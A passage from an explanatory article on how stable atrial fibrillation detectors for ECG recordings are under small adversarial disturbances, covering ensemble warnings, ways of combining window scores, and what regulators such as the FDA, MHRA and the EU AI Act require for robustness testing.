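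The groups with different features and frequencies, which gained almost no accuracy under attack, were much better at giving this warning. Under smooth disturbances of 50 microvolts, a warning accompanied 67% of their wrong verdicts, averaged over all possible cut-offs, compared with 17% for ordinary groups. On undisturbed recordings the figures were 20% and 14%, so the warning misses most everyday errors. The disturbances were also chosen only to change the verdict. An attacker who knew about the warning could look for ones that fool all three networks in the same way and keep *I* low.

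Wiedeman and Wang then simulated a clinic where half the recordings had disturbances of various sizes and doctors read those with the least certain predictions. On the 2017 data, groups with different features or frequencies left fewer errors than ordinary groups. The simulation assumes the doctors are always right, which is too generous for the difficult strips such a system would send them.

Software with a single network could test each new recording's stability by running it at 30 slightly different starting points and with a few mild drifts added, then refer the recording if the AF probability varies by more than, say, 0.3. This takes a few dozen runs of the network and detects instability to those shifts and drifts, but not to a disturbance fitted using the network's gradient.

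Repeating the recording works best when the cause is temporary. If chance noise triggers a false alarm in one in ten recordings of a healthy patient, and the errors are independent, two in a row will both be false alarms only once in a hundred times. If the cause is the patient's unusually small P wave, the second recording will probably trigger one too. When AF comes and goes, a rule that requires two positive recordings can also miss a real episode that ended between them. Alsuleman and colleagues propose a watch that would report how long an ECG the patient needs for a diagnosis. A longer recording is a sensible response to an unstable score because it adds evidence without discarding the first result.

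Averaging several windows of one recording has a similar weakness. Suppose four windows score 0.03 and a fifth scores 0.96:

| Way of combining | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.96 |
| Average probability | 0.22 |
| Average log-odds, converted back | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.03 |

The median gives the best answer if the fifth window is a corner case, but if that window contains a genuine burst of AF, the median misses it and the highest score is right. Drift throughout the recording can also shift all five scores in the same direction, in which case none of these methods helps. Alsuleman and colleagues know of no established method for validating summaries built from separate windows, so a developer who combines window scores should repeat the search on the combined score.

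### What regulators ask for

Regulators require medical device developers to manage risks but mostly let them choose which stability test to use. Alsuleman and colleagues summarise the principles published in January 2025 by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the American FDA and the British MHRA. Under these principles, developers should test their devices, monitor them throughout the product's life, and use data that represent the patients. Their case study's questions on technical robustness concern poor data and failure to generalise. The measurements it describes in detail are for uncertainty and fairness.

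Those uncertainty measurements would not reveal a corner case because neither involves altering the recording. Calibration compares groups of scores with how often AF occurs, and sharpness measures how close scores are to 0 or 1. A network can do well on both even if changing a recording by 10 microvolts would reverse some of its scores.

The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada have also agreed on five principles for predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its software and how it will check them. A developer can use such a plan to commit to searching for sensitive cases again after every retraining, with the disturbances and the pass mark fixed in advance.

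Once the high-risk duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 take effect, Article 15 will require resilience to errors and faults, and measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. These duties will cover most AF software that needs outside approval as a medical device. The Act doesn't specify a maximum perturbation size in microvolts or an acceptable failure rate.

*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2025 conference paper, says that while the standards are still in development, manufacturers have to choose their own measures of robustness based on the intended use and the risks they have identified. The outcome depends heavily on the competence of the people who identify the risks. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on a scheme in which the regulator worked with developers until March 2026, acknowledges that existing frameworks were not built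 for the questions that AI raises.

An AF developer therefore has to set the standard herself and justify it. Her risk file should state which disturbances she allowed, how large an *S* she accepts and for what share of recordings, how thoroughly she searched, and which version of the network she tested. Without those details, a regulator can't tell a stable network from one that wasn't searched thoroughly.
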